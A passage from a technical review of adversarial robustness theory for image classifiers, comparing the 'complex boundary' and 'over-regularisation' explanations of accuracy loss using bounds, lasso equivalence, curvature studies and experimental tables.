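The attacker can push every input onto that surface, which hides the class. A robust classifier therefore has to encode the class at each grid position, and the construction allows any assignment of classes to positions. If networks of a given size can fit every assignment, their VC dimension is at least $K^{d-1}$. With ten positions per coordinate, that is 100 in three dimensions and ten billion in eleven. A network's VC dimension grows only polynomially with its number of weights, so the number of weights has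 to grow exponentially with the input dimension. Li and colleagues show that this is true even if the network is allowed a small share of errors.

They describe this proof as a formal version of the folklore that adversarial training needs a more complicated boundary. However, the hard task is essentially a huge table of arbitrary answers. The answers at neighbouring grid positions are unrelated, whereas photographs of cats have much in common. The result for k-dimensional surfaces seems more realistic, because images probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but that theorem also requires the attacker to stay on the surface. A real attacker can change pixels in ways that no camera would produce.

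Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, give finer bounds for the training set alone. They express the ℓ2 attack radius as a fraction ρ of half the distance between the closest training points of different classes, so the balls around those points touch at ρ = 1. When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough with or without robustness, but for CIFAR-10 that threshold is only about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Above 1/(5√d), which is about 0.004 for CIFAR-10, their construction needs about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters. This exceeds Nd at large radii partly because Kim and colleagues count every weight, including zeros. The number of parameters rises steeply with the radius but never becomes exponential.

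Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, combine the cheap task with ordinary accuracy. They assume that inputs are bounded, that the classes are more than twice the attack radius apart, and that a network of moderate size classifies clean inputs well but fails under attack. Call that network $f_{\text{clean}}$. They then build this classifier:

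$$f_S(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies within the attack radius of training point } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier $f_S$ has no robust error on the training set and almost no clean error on new inputs, but it fails when someone attacks a new input. Storing $N$ training points in $d$ dimensions takes only about $Nd$ extra parameters, whereas robustness on new inputs can require exponentially many. Li and Li suggest that adversarial training ends up with something like $f_S$ because it needs far fewer parameters.

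They also prove that gradient descent can lead there. In their model, one patch of each input contains a signal that reveals the class, the other patches contain random noise, and the attacker can nearly erase the signal. A two-layer network learns part of the signal, then memorises the noise in each training example. In a simulation with 20 training examples, its accuracy on new inputs was 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% with one. But the simulated attack could remove the signal completely, so no classifier could have done better than guessing on new inputs under attack.

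On CIFAR-10, widening a network tenfold raised its robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%. Li and Li report that the robust generalisation gap stayed large at first as the fit improved, then shrank gradually in still larger networks. This fits the idea that networks learn to store the cubes before they learn a robust rule.

This answers the objection for robust error, but it makes the loss of clean accuracy harder to explain. The classifier $f_S$ has almost no clean error, so a network that memorised in this way would lose almost no accuracy on unaltered images, whereas real networks do lose accuracy. Explaining that loss requires an addition to the theory, such as Nakkiran's trade-off, in which a model of limited capacity gives up accurate but fragile features to gain some robustness. In its simplest form, however, that trade-off should also stop the model from fitting the attacked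 training set.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate the number of parameters to smoothness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a small constant means that small attacks have small effects. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the noise and the closeness of fit, they show that

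$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting n examples usually takes about n parameters. With that many parameters (p = n) and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the bound is about 55. Lowering it to 1 takes nd parameters, or about 154 million.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions which implies that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that any one such function, with Lipschitz constant L, matches n noisy labels is at most roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with p parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². The theorem also assumes bounded parameters, squared error and ℓ2 distance.

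About nd parameters are also enough to fit the data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke show this with a function that stores all the training inputs and labels and places a smooth bump over each input. The function is zero everywhere else, so it is useless on new inputs. The law therefore concerns smooth memorisation, as do the upper bounds for robust training error. Bubeck and Sellke call the law's relation to robust generalisation an open problem.

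They nevertheless compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in what they call a highly speculative discussion. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They guess that MNIST images really vary in between 15 and 150 dimensions, which gives a predicted requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. Similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

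The factor of d depends on the assumption about inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary distributions, so about n parameters may be enough for some of them. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers and finds that models that are too small can fit their data only with large Lipschitz constants or low-confidence predictions.

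*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes up the open problem. It shows that a smooth function which fits noisy labels too closely must have a robust generalisation gap, because its loss on new inputs can't fall below the noise. This gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order $n^{1/d}$, the same order as without an attacker. For functions with small loss, the bound also depends on the attack radius and the size of the training set. The link between the two subjects is real but weak for images. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, and the result doesn't give a number of parameters.

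### Bends, parameters, data and computation

People who say that robustness needs "more complexity" may mean that the boundary has more bends, that the model needs more parameters, that learning takes more data, or that the computation is harder. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

The chessboard rule has far more bends than a straight line but takes less data to learn. Nakkiran's rounding rule has exponentially many flat pieces, yet a network needs only a few extra units per input to compute it. So even if robust boundaries have more bends, it doesn't follow that robust networks must be larger or need more training examples.

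Needing more data is also separate from needing more parameters. Nakkiran distinguishes between a robust classifier that the model can't represent and one that it can represent but can't learn from the available examples. A larger network would be the natural remedy only in the first case. For the second, Nakkiran cites earlier work in which robust learning takes polynomially more data.

Computation can be an obstacle even when the model is large enough and there is enough data. Nakkiran cites a task in which no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a robust classifier, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the task with the hard function g, even running a trained robust classifier takes exponential time.

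### Bias instead of variance

In the example of squares in the plane, each training set seemed to bend the boundary in its own way, which produces variance. If the model can't represent the robust rule, a different training set of the same size doesn't help. The model has to learn a simpler rule, and if it learns the same one every time, the extra error is bias.

Away from its training points, Li and Li's classifier $f_S$ equals $f_{\text{clean}}$, whatever the training set. When an attacked test picture fools $f_{\text{clean}}$, the networks from nearly all training sets give the same wrong answer, so the squared bias is close to 1 and the variance close to 0. The same reasoning applies to clean error if every network stops using the same fragile features.

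But a limited model may be able to learn several equally good classifiers. In the voting task, the classifier that reads only one number had the lowest robust error in the table, and it could read any of the 40,000 numbers equally well. If each training set leads the model to use a different number, the average probability for the correct class on a clean input is about 0.51. The squared bias is then 0.24 and the variance 0.25, and a vote among many such classifiers would almost always be right on clean inputs.

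Finding mostly bias would therefore count against the two-dimensional drawings. It would be equally compatible with a robust rule that the model cannot learn and with the rival explanation, which also predicts bias.

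## The opposing view: adversarial training smooths and constrains the model

The rival explanation begins with linear classifiers, because we can work out exactly how adversarial training affects them. Training on the worst change to each input is the same as normal training with a penalty on large weights. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which means any constraint that makes a learned function simpler or less sensitive to its training sample. On this view, adversarially trained networks lose accuracy because they are regularised too strongly.

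### The exact result for linear classifiers

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds the results. The total is ⟨x, θ⟩, where θ is the vector of weights. The true class y is +1 or −1, and the margin y⟨x, θ⟩ is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, is log(1 + exp(−margin)), so it falls as the margin grows.

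Now let an attacker add a change δ of size at most ε.

1. The new margin is y⟨x, θ⟩ + y⟨δ, θ⟩. The attacker controls only the second term.
2. A smaller margin always means a larger loss, so the worst change is the one that makes the second term as negative as possible.
3. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker moves every input number by ε in the harmful direction. Each number takes ε times the absolute value of its weight off the margin, so the total loss of margin is ε times the sum of those absolute values.
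4. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker moves a distance ε straight against the weights, which takes off ε times their ordinary length.

In both cases the margin falls by ε times what mathematicians call the dual norm of the weights, written ‖θ‖\*. The adversarial loss is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle}\right)=\log\!\left(1+e^{-y\langle x,\theta\rangle+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*}\right).$$

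Yu and colleagues give the ℓ2 version of this formula. Its penalty does not depend on the input x, so every point loses the same amount of margin.

With weights (1, 1) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the absolute weights add up to 2, so each point's margin falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A point with margin 1 then has an effective margin of 0.8, and its loss rises from 0.313 to 0.371. For a point with margin 5, the loss rises only from 0.0067 to 0.0082. For a misclassified point with margin −1, it rises from 1.313 to 1.463. The penalty therefore matters most for points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

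Because the penalty sits inside the loss, it differs somewhat from an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. If every training point has a positive effective margin, larger weights still lower the loss. In the example, doubling the weights doubles the effective margin to 1.6. The penalty mainly changes the direction of the weights. The weights (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same ordinary length, but their absolute values add up to 2 and 1.41, so an ℓ∞ attacker does less damage to the second.

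Nakkiran's voting task shows how much accuracy a model can lose this way. A weight adds at most 0.02 times its size to the average margin, and an attack of radius 0.5 subtracts 0.5 times that size. Any non-zero weights therefore have a negative average margin under attack, so their average loss is higher than log 2, the loss when every weight is zero. With unlimited data, adversarial logistic regression would set every weight to zero and give both classes a probability of one half, although a normal linear classifier is almost always right. For the correct class, the squared bias would be 0.25 and the variance zero. The model loses accuracy because it gives up every feature it could have used, not because its boundary becomes more complex.

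### Robust regression and the lasso

Statisticians knew of a similar equivalence before anyone attacked deep networks. The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) showed that the lasso also solves a regression problem in which an attacker perturbs the inputs.

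Put the inputs in a table A with one row per training example and one column per feature, and the target values in a list b. The attacker may change column j by an amount δⱼ with ℓ2 norm at most cⱼ. Xu and colleagues prove that, for any weights θ,

$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|_2\le c_j}\|b-(A+\Delta)\theta\|_2=\|b-A\theta\|_2+\sum_j c_j|\theta_j|,$$

where Δ is the table of changes. Changing column j shifts the predictions by θⱼδⱼ, which has length at most cⱼ|θⱼ|, so the total error can't grow by more than the sum on the right. The attacker reaches that limit by pointing every shift in the direction of the existing error. Minimising the right-hand side gives the lasso when all the cⱼ are equal (up to a change in the weight of the penalty, since the lasso usually squares the error).

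Xu and colleagues use this to explain why some weights are zero, since a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it remains relevant under every permitted disturbance. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) lists similar equivalences for ridge regression, which penalises the ordinary length of the weights, and for support vector machines. The lasso result now appears in textbooks, including *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

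In the lasso result, the attacker has a budget for each whole column of the table, shared among all the examples, whereas in adversarial training each picture has its own budget. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) also covers this second case, and finds that robust training is exactly equivalent to regularisation for regression that minimises absolute errors, because the attack adds ε‖θ‖\* to the absolute error on every example. With squared errors, the loss on each example becomes (|error| + ε‖θ‖\*)², which still rises with the size of the weights, but the weight term is no longer a separate penalty.

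The lasso also shows that regularisation doesn't make a model steadier in every sense. Xu and colleagues prove that an algorithm that encourages sparse solutions can't be stable, which means roughly that replacing one training example can change the result a lot. This is a worst-case result, so variance may still fall on average, but a method that keeps only a few features may keep different ones when the training data changes.

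### A penalty on the length of the boundary

A linear boundary can't bend, so the results above don't directly contradict the drawings with squares. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) allows boundaries of any shape. It proves that adversarial training with two classes is equivalent to minimising the ordinary risk plus a "nonlocal perimeter" of the region the classifier assigns to one class.

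*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) describes work linking adversarial training at small radii to a penalty on the perimeter of the decision boundary. When the loss is the error rate, this penalty comes from what Zhang and colleagues call boundary error, the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within ε of the boundary. If inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and ε is an ℓ2 radius of 0.01, the strip around a straight boundary across the square is 0.02 wide and holds about 2% of the inputs. The strip around a winding boundary three times as long holds about 6%, provided the bends are wide compared with ε. Adversarial training therefore favours the winding boundary only if it reduces clean error by more than about four percentage points.

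This may be the best theoretical argument that adversarial training simplifies the boundary itself. However, the penalty applies only where the boundary runs close to data, and a training set leaves most of the space empty. In the earlier three-point example at ε = 0.75, the straight line y = 0.8 lies within ε of one of the three points, so its penalty is one third. The V-shaped boundary passes between the squares and has no penalty, so the perimeter penalty favours the bent boundary on that training set. The strip argument holds when inputs fill the space around the boundary, while the drawings apply when a few training points have wide gaps between them.

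### Smaller gaps and less confident networks

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, apply the idea of regularisation to deep networks. They too draw points with a ball around each, but they reach the opposite conclusion. Requiring the boundary to stay out of the balls leaves fewer possible boundaries, which should lower variance and raise bias. The extreme case is a constant classifier, which does equally badly on training and test data and so has no generalisation gap.

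Their theorem limits the generalisation gap, measured with a loss that is 1 for wrong answers and falls to 0 once the correct class leads by a score of γ. With probability at least 1 − η over the choice of m training examples,

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\max\Big\{0,\,1-\frac{u_{\min}}{\gamma}\Big\}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log 2\,(C/\varepsilon)^k+2\log(1/\eta)}{m}}.$$

Here the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface, and C depends on that surface. $u_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the lead of one class over the others near the training examples. It is the product of the smallest distance to the boundary near those examples, the smallest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and a factor for the last layer. Robustness can lower the bound by keeping this distance above zero.

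The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for images. Even with k = 10, C/ε = 10 and 50,000 training examples, its square-root term is about 526, while the loss can't exceed 1. The bound also seems to imply that smaller leads go with larger gaps, but Wen and colleagues found that smaller leads went with smaller gaps in the loss. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose and use it only to decide what to measure.

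They trained networks at radii of 4, 8 and 16/255, with a 56-layer network on the two CIFAR datasets and a wide 50-layer one on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The results at the two ends of the range were:

| Dataset | Radius | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 99.51% | 88.86% | 10.65 | 0.669 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 95.97% | 84.89% | 11.08 | 0.545 |
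| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 88.73% | 61.31% | 27.42 | 1.706 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 82.17% | 59.43% | 22.74 | 1.408 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0 | 79.12% | 63.43% | 15.69 | 0.687 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16/255 | 60.73% | 57.36% | 3.37 | 0.165 |

The rival explanation fits the Tiny-ImageNet results very well. Adversarial training lowered training accuracy by 18 points and test accuracy by 6, leaving almost no gap between them, as one would expect from a model under too strong a constraint. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well, because the gap between training and test loss shrank but the gap in accuracy grew slightly, and in a 110-layer network it grew from 10.75 to 13.40 points.

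Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' confidence. As the radius grew, the networks' scores for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class moved closer together. More test pictures fell just on the wrong side of the boundary, which raised the error rate, but the networks were less confident in their wrong answers. Cross-entropy is much higher for confident mistakes: a probability of 0.001 for the correct class gives a loss of 6.9, while a probability of 0.2 gives only 1.6. The gap in loss can therefore shrink while the gap in accuracy grows.

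I think the loss is the worse measure for a dispute about boundaries, although Wen and colleagues prefer it as a measure of generalisation. The loss depends on the network's confidence, which can change without the boundary moving. For example, dividing all of a network's class scores by ten before converting them to probabilities would make it much less confident but leave its boundary where it was.

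Wen and colleagues have more direct evidence of smoothing. On CIFAR-10, an attack of radius 4/255 changed the loss on a test image by an average of 0.134 in the network trained at 4/255, and by 0.089 in the one trained at 16/255. The stronger training also made most layers stretch their inputs more equally across directions. They conjecture that the network can't separate an attacker's changes from real differences between classes inside its layers, and so it flattens both.

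### How far apart the classes are

If the classes were too close together, no smooth function could separate them accurately. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this was true of four image datasets. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The cubes of radius r around examples from different classes then don't overlap, so a classifier can be robust at radius r.

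The distances below are ℓ∞ distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The last column comes from a further test in which Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random.

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Needed (2ε) | Smallest distance between classes | The same with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
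| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

For CIFAR-10, this means any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness steps in at least one colour value, while the usual attack moves each value by 8. Test pictures were just as far from training pictures of other classes. Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

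They then prove that r-separated data always allows a classifier that is accurate and robust. For each class i, define

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\times\text{(distance from } x \text{ to the nearest possible input of class } i),$$

and choose the class with the smallest value. The proof has three steps.

1. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so the Lipschitz constant of each $f_i$ is at most 1/r.
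2. At an input of class y, the value $f_y$ is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other value is at least 2.
3. An attack of radius r can raise $f_y$ to at most 1 and lower the others to at least 1. With any smaller attack, the correct class still has the smallest value.

For the CIFAR-10 training set, r is 0.106. An attack of radius 0.031 can raise the correct class's value from 0 to about 0.29, while the other classes' values stay above 1.7. The proof needs only a *local* Lipschitz constant, measured within distance r of each input, because the slope matters only near the data.

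Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task. They contrast image data with an earlier example by Tsipras and colleagues, in which accuracy and robustness conflict. In that example, the classes overlap, and the attack radius is at least as large as the distance between the class averages.

The proof shows that a classifier exists, but it builds that classifier from distances to every possible image of each class, and nobody knows those distances. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements concern particular datasets and can't guarantee separation among all possible images. The theorem would also apply to the CIFAR-10 training images with random labels, because they are still twice as far apart as the usual radius requires. It would give a smooth, robust classifier for that training set even though the labels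 contain no rule for a network to learn.

They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the test pictures included in the training data, and it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under PGD. This shows that the network has enough capacity to be accurate and robust on those pictures, but not that it would generalise to new ones.

### Slow functions with winding boundaries

The theorem also does not restrict the shape of the boundary. One of the drawings by Yang and colleagues shows two classes arranged in interleaved spirals. Their function changes gradually from one arm to the next, but its boundary follows the spirals all the way round. Yu and colleagues list another of the drawings, in which the boundary bends around squares, as one of the sources of the complex-boundary picture. Yang and colleagues therefore provide evidence for both sides without contradicting themselves.

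The three-point example makes the distinction precise. Its nearest points of opposite classes, such as (0,0) and (2,1), are 2 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so r is 1. For two classes, Yang and colleagues use the single function

$$f(x)=\frac{\text{distance to A}-\text{distance to B}}{2r}$$

and choose class B wherever f is positive. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and it is robust at every radius below 1. But no straight line is robust once the radius reaches 0.5, so its boundary must bend. Between (0,0) and (2,1), the boundary even has a vertical stretch, at x = 1. The function is equally smooth at every radius, while a robust boundary has to become steeper and steeper as the radius approaches 1.

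A function can also be steep and have a simple boundary. Multiplying a linear function by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times steeper but doesn't move its flat boundary. A low Lipschitz constant is therefore evidence that the output changes slowly, but we can only determine whether the boundary is simple by measuring it directly, for example by its curvature.

Yang and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants for trained networks by searching near each test image for the change that moved the output most. Their CIFAR-10 results each come from one training run. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty to normal training based on how steeply the loss changes with the input.

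| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Lipschitz estimate | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.7 | 6.19 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.5 | 14.16 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.2 | 16.33 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.1 | 14.47 |

Gradient regularisation supports the opposing view. It doesn't train the network to classify every point in a cube correctly, yet it reduced accuracy even more than adversarial training did, so smoothing alone can apparently lower accuracy. But smoothness doesn't predict accuracy reliably, because the TRADES network was the smoothest of the four and more accurate than the other two smooth ones.

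The accuracy gaps fit the rival view less well. Yang and colleagues note that, for linear classifiers, a smaller Lipschitz constant means a larger margin and better generalisation. In these networks, adversarial training reduced the constant by a factor of 16, but the accuracy gap more than doubled.

Further regularisation also helped. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 83.51% to 85.20%. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, limiting how much each layer could stretch its input raised clean accuracy at radius 8/255 from 87.51% to 88.87%. Adversarial training may constrain how fast the output changes near each picture while still letting the network memorise its training set in other ways. If it had made these networks too simple in every respect, another constraint should have made them worse.

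### Rising bias and falling variance

Regularisation usually raises bias and lowers variance, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the right answer is 1 and models trained on different samples predict 1 on average, with a variance of 0.25. Shrinking every prediction to 80% of its value gives a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so the total error falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Shrinking to 40% gives a squared bias of 0.36 and a variance of 0.04, so the total rises to 0.40. If the perturbation radius ε acts like the amount of shrinkage, bias should rise with ε and variance should fall. Under the complex-boundary explanation, variance should instead rise with ε and make up most of the extra error.

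The rival view also has to explain how a network can be over-constrained when it fits its attacked training set almost perfectly. Yu and colleagues suggest implicit regularisation, which means that the training method tends to produce some functions rather than others among the many that fit the data equally well. Adversarial training might always produce slowly varying functions, which would make similar mistakes whichever sample they were trained on. This is plausible but less precise than the linear result, because nobody has written down the penalty that a deep network is supposed to minimise.

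Falling variance would also be limited evidence about boundaries, because lower confidence alone can reduce variance. Suppose that networks trained on half of all training sets give the correct class of a picture a probability of 0.9, and the other networks give it 0.1. The squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is 0.16. If adversarial training made the same networks less confident, so that they gave 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the squared bias would stay at 0.25 and the variance would drop to 0.01. With two classes, every network would still choose the same class as before, so their boundaries would put the picture on different sides just as often.

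## Are the boundaries of robust networks in fact more complex?

Both explanations make claims about the shape of the decision boundary, and several groups have examined trained networks to see how adversarial training changes it. The boundary seems to get flatter near ordinary images, and in small networks it also has fewer flat pieces. One study reaches the opposite conclusion, but it relies on the networks' predictions at selected points instead of examining the boundary itself. The studies also measure complexity differently, so two of them can reach different conclusions and both be right.

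### The curvature of the loss

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) made an early measurement of the loss rather than the boundary. They trained 18-layer networks normally on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, then continued training them on adversarial examples for 20 and 10 epochs respectively. Comparing each network before and after this further training helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between training runs.

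They measured how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the input moves. The second derivatives of the loss form a table called the Hessian, H, with 3,072 rows and columns. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along 3,072 perpendicular directions, and if they are all zero, the loss changes at a constant rate near the picture. The full table is expensive to compute, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the gradients at two nearby inputs:

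$$Hz\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h},$$

where z is a direction and h a small step. The step can't be too small, because a network of ReLU units is made of linear pieces. Within one piece, the second derivatives of its class scores are exactly zero, and all the bending happens at the joins. A larger step can cross some of the joins.

The curvature, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply on both datasets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show this only in plots, but their attack results on CIFAR-10 support it. At radius 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step PGD attack. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. A one-step attack follows the slope at the original image, so it can work nearly as well as a longer attack only if the slope hardly changes nearby.

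They also explain why lower curvature should help. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the network makes a mistake, ‖g‖ the steepness of the loss at the picture, and ν its largest curvature. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the picture, the smallest successful ℓ2 attack has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, this length is close to 1 when the curvature is close to 0. It falls to 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and to 0.33 at 12. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, and the gradient was closer to that direction after the extra training than before it.

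To test whether flattening causes robustness, they trained without adversarial examples and penalised the curvature directly. The penalty is the squared change in the gradient between a picture and a nearby point. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The figures in the adversarial training rows come from Mądry and colleagues, so the comparison is rough.

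| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | Normal | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 18 layers | Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| 18 layers | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Normal | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Wide | Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Penalising curvature reduced clean accuracy by 13.7 points in the smaller network and 11.5 points in the wide one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy falls because the network becomes more contorted. It fits the rival view much better, as does the drop in accuracy that Yang and colleagues found when they penalised the steepness of the loss.

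However, the curvature of the loss, like its steepness, can change without any change in the boundary. For example, halving the weights of a linear classifier divides the largest curvature of the loss at the boundary by four. The lower confidence of adversarially trained networks may therefore account for part of the drop in curvature.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the boundary only in two-dimensional slices through the input space, each containing a direction perpendicular to the boundary and a random direction. The boundaries looked flatter after adversarial training, but the appearance of a slice depends heavily on its directions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reproduces four slices of one network's boundary near one image. The boundary is strongly curved in two of them, flat in the third, and very far from the image in the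 fourth, which uses two random directions.

### The curvature of the boundary itself

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the boundary in the full input space. The network gives classes i and j the same score on the boundary between them, so the difference F = fᵢ − fⱼ is zero there. The gradient of F is perpendicular to the boundary.

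The measurement is like carrying a pole along a surface while keeping it perpendicular to the ground. The pole keeps its direction on flat ground and tilts on curved ground. For each direction of travel, the *shape operator* gives the direction and rate of the tilt. In certain directions, the pole tilts only straight forwards or backwards, and the rates of tilt in those directions are the *principal curvatures*. A sphere of radius r has a curvature of 1/r in every direction. A cylinder of radius r has a curvature of 1/r around its circumference and 0 along its length. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures, one fewer than the number of input values.

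Unlike the curvature of the loss, the principal curvatures of the boundary don't depend on how confident the network is.

Paiton and colleagues compared two 50-layer networks of the same design. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and the other adversarially, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Both networks used smooth units in place of ReLU, because principal curvatures require second derivatives. They used 50 test images, five per class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that would alter the predicted class, then the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had ten directions. They measured the boundary's curvature where these directions met it.

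The principal curvatures were closer to zero in the adversarially trained network, so its boundary was flatter. Paiton and colleagues plot the curvatures but do not give their values, which makes it hard to say how much flatter the boundary was.

Paiton and colleagues also examined the boundary between pairs of ordinary test images, which was less curved than the boundary near adversarial examples. Adversarial training seemed to flatten this part of the boundary too, but they plot only the average of its principal curvatures at each point. A saddle-shaped surface with curvatures of 5 and −5 averages zero but is far from flat. Averaging could also hide curvature near adversarial examples, where every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, but there they plot the individual values as well. The evidence for flattening is therefore stronger near adversarial examples than between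 test images.

The boundary was more curved along the directions found by the attack than along random ones, and the two networks also differed more along the attack directions. Slices in random directions may therefore understate the effect of adversarial training.

#### Checks on the curvature measurements

Paiton and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger 70-layer design, using 10 images and 8 directions per image, and found largely similar curvatures. Results on MNIST were broadly consistent. They trained only one network of each kind on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they trained five of each, but they report comparing these runs only by distance to the boundary, not by curvature. We therefore don't know how much curvature varies from one training run to another.

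They tested their formula on spheres of radius r in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, where the correct curvature is 1/r, and it was accurate to within rounding error. They report that two earlier formulas failed the same test. The failure of one, by Poole and colleagues, is less serious than it looks. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1, every curvature should be 10, and the formula's average error was 1. This is the error we would expect if the formula gave nine correct curvatures and a spurious zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. One extra zero would hardly matter among 3,072 values. The other formula, from a thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, has much larger errors, but the 2018 study of the loss didn't use it.

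Paiton and colleagues' printed derivation appears to contain a slip. In the second derivative with respect to coordinates i and j, one term has the index j where it should have i. The sphere test can't detect this, because the affected terms are zero for a sphere. The results are unaffected if the slip is only in the printed formula, but if the code contains it too, the computed curvatures of both networks are unreliable, although it isn't obvious that the error would favour either.

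#### Flatter boundaries and lower accuracy

The normally trained network had a clean accuracy of 95.25%, and the adversarially trained one 90.83%. Under perturbations within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, their accuracies were 0.0% and 65.4%. The adversarially trained network had the flatter boundary, but it made almost twice as many mistakes on unaltered images. If sharp bends in the boundary near the images were causing the extra mistakes, we would expect the network with the flatter boundary to make fewer of them.

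The robust network's surroundings were more varied in one respect. Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong classes the network predicted within the 50 closest perpendicular directions around an image. After adversarial training, the wrong answers were spread more evenly over the other classes for eight of the ten original classes, but for only six in the 70-layer design. But the robust network's boundary is further away, so the search covers a larger region and may reach more classes for that reason alone.

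### Counting the flat pieces

In a network of ReLU units, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, so we can measure its complexity by counting the pieces. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, worked out how to do this exactly for two classes:

1. Rewrite the network's output as P − N, where P and N are each the maximum of a list of linear functions.
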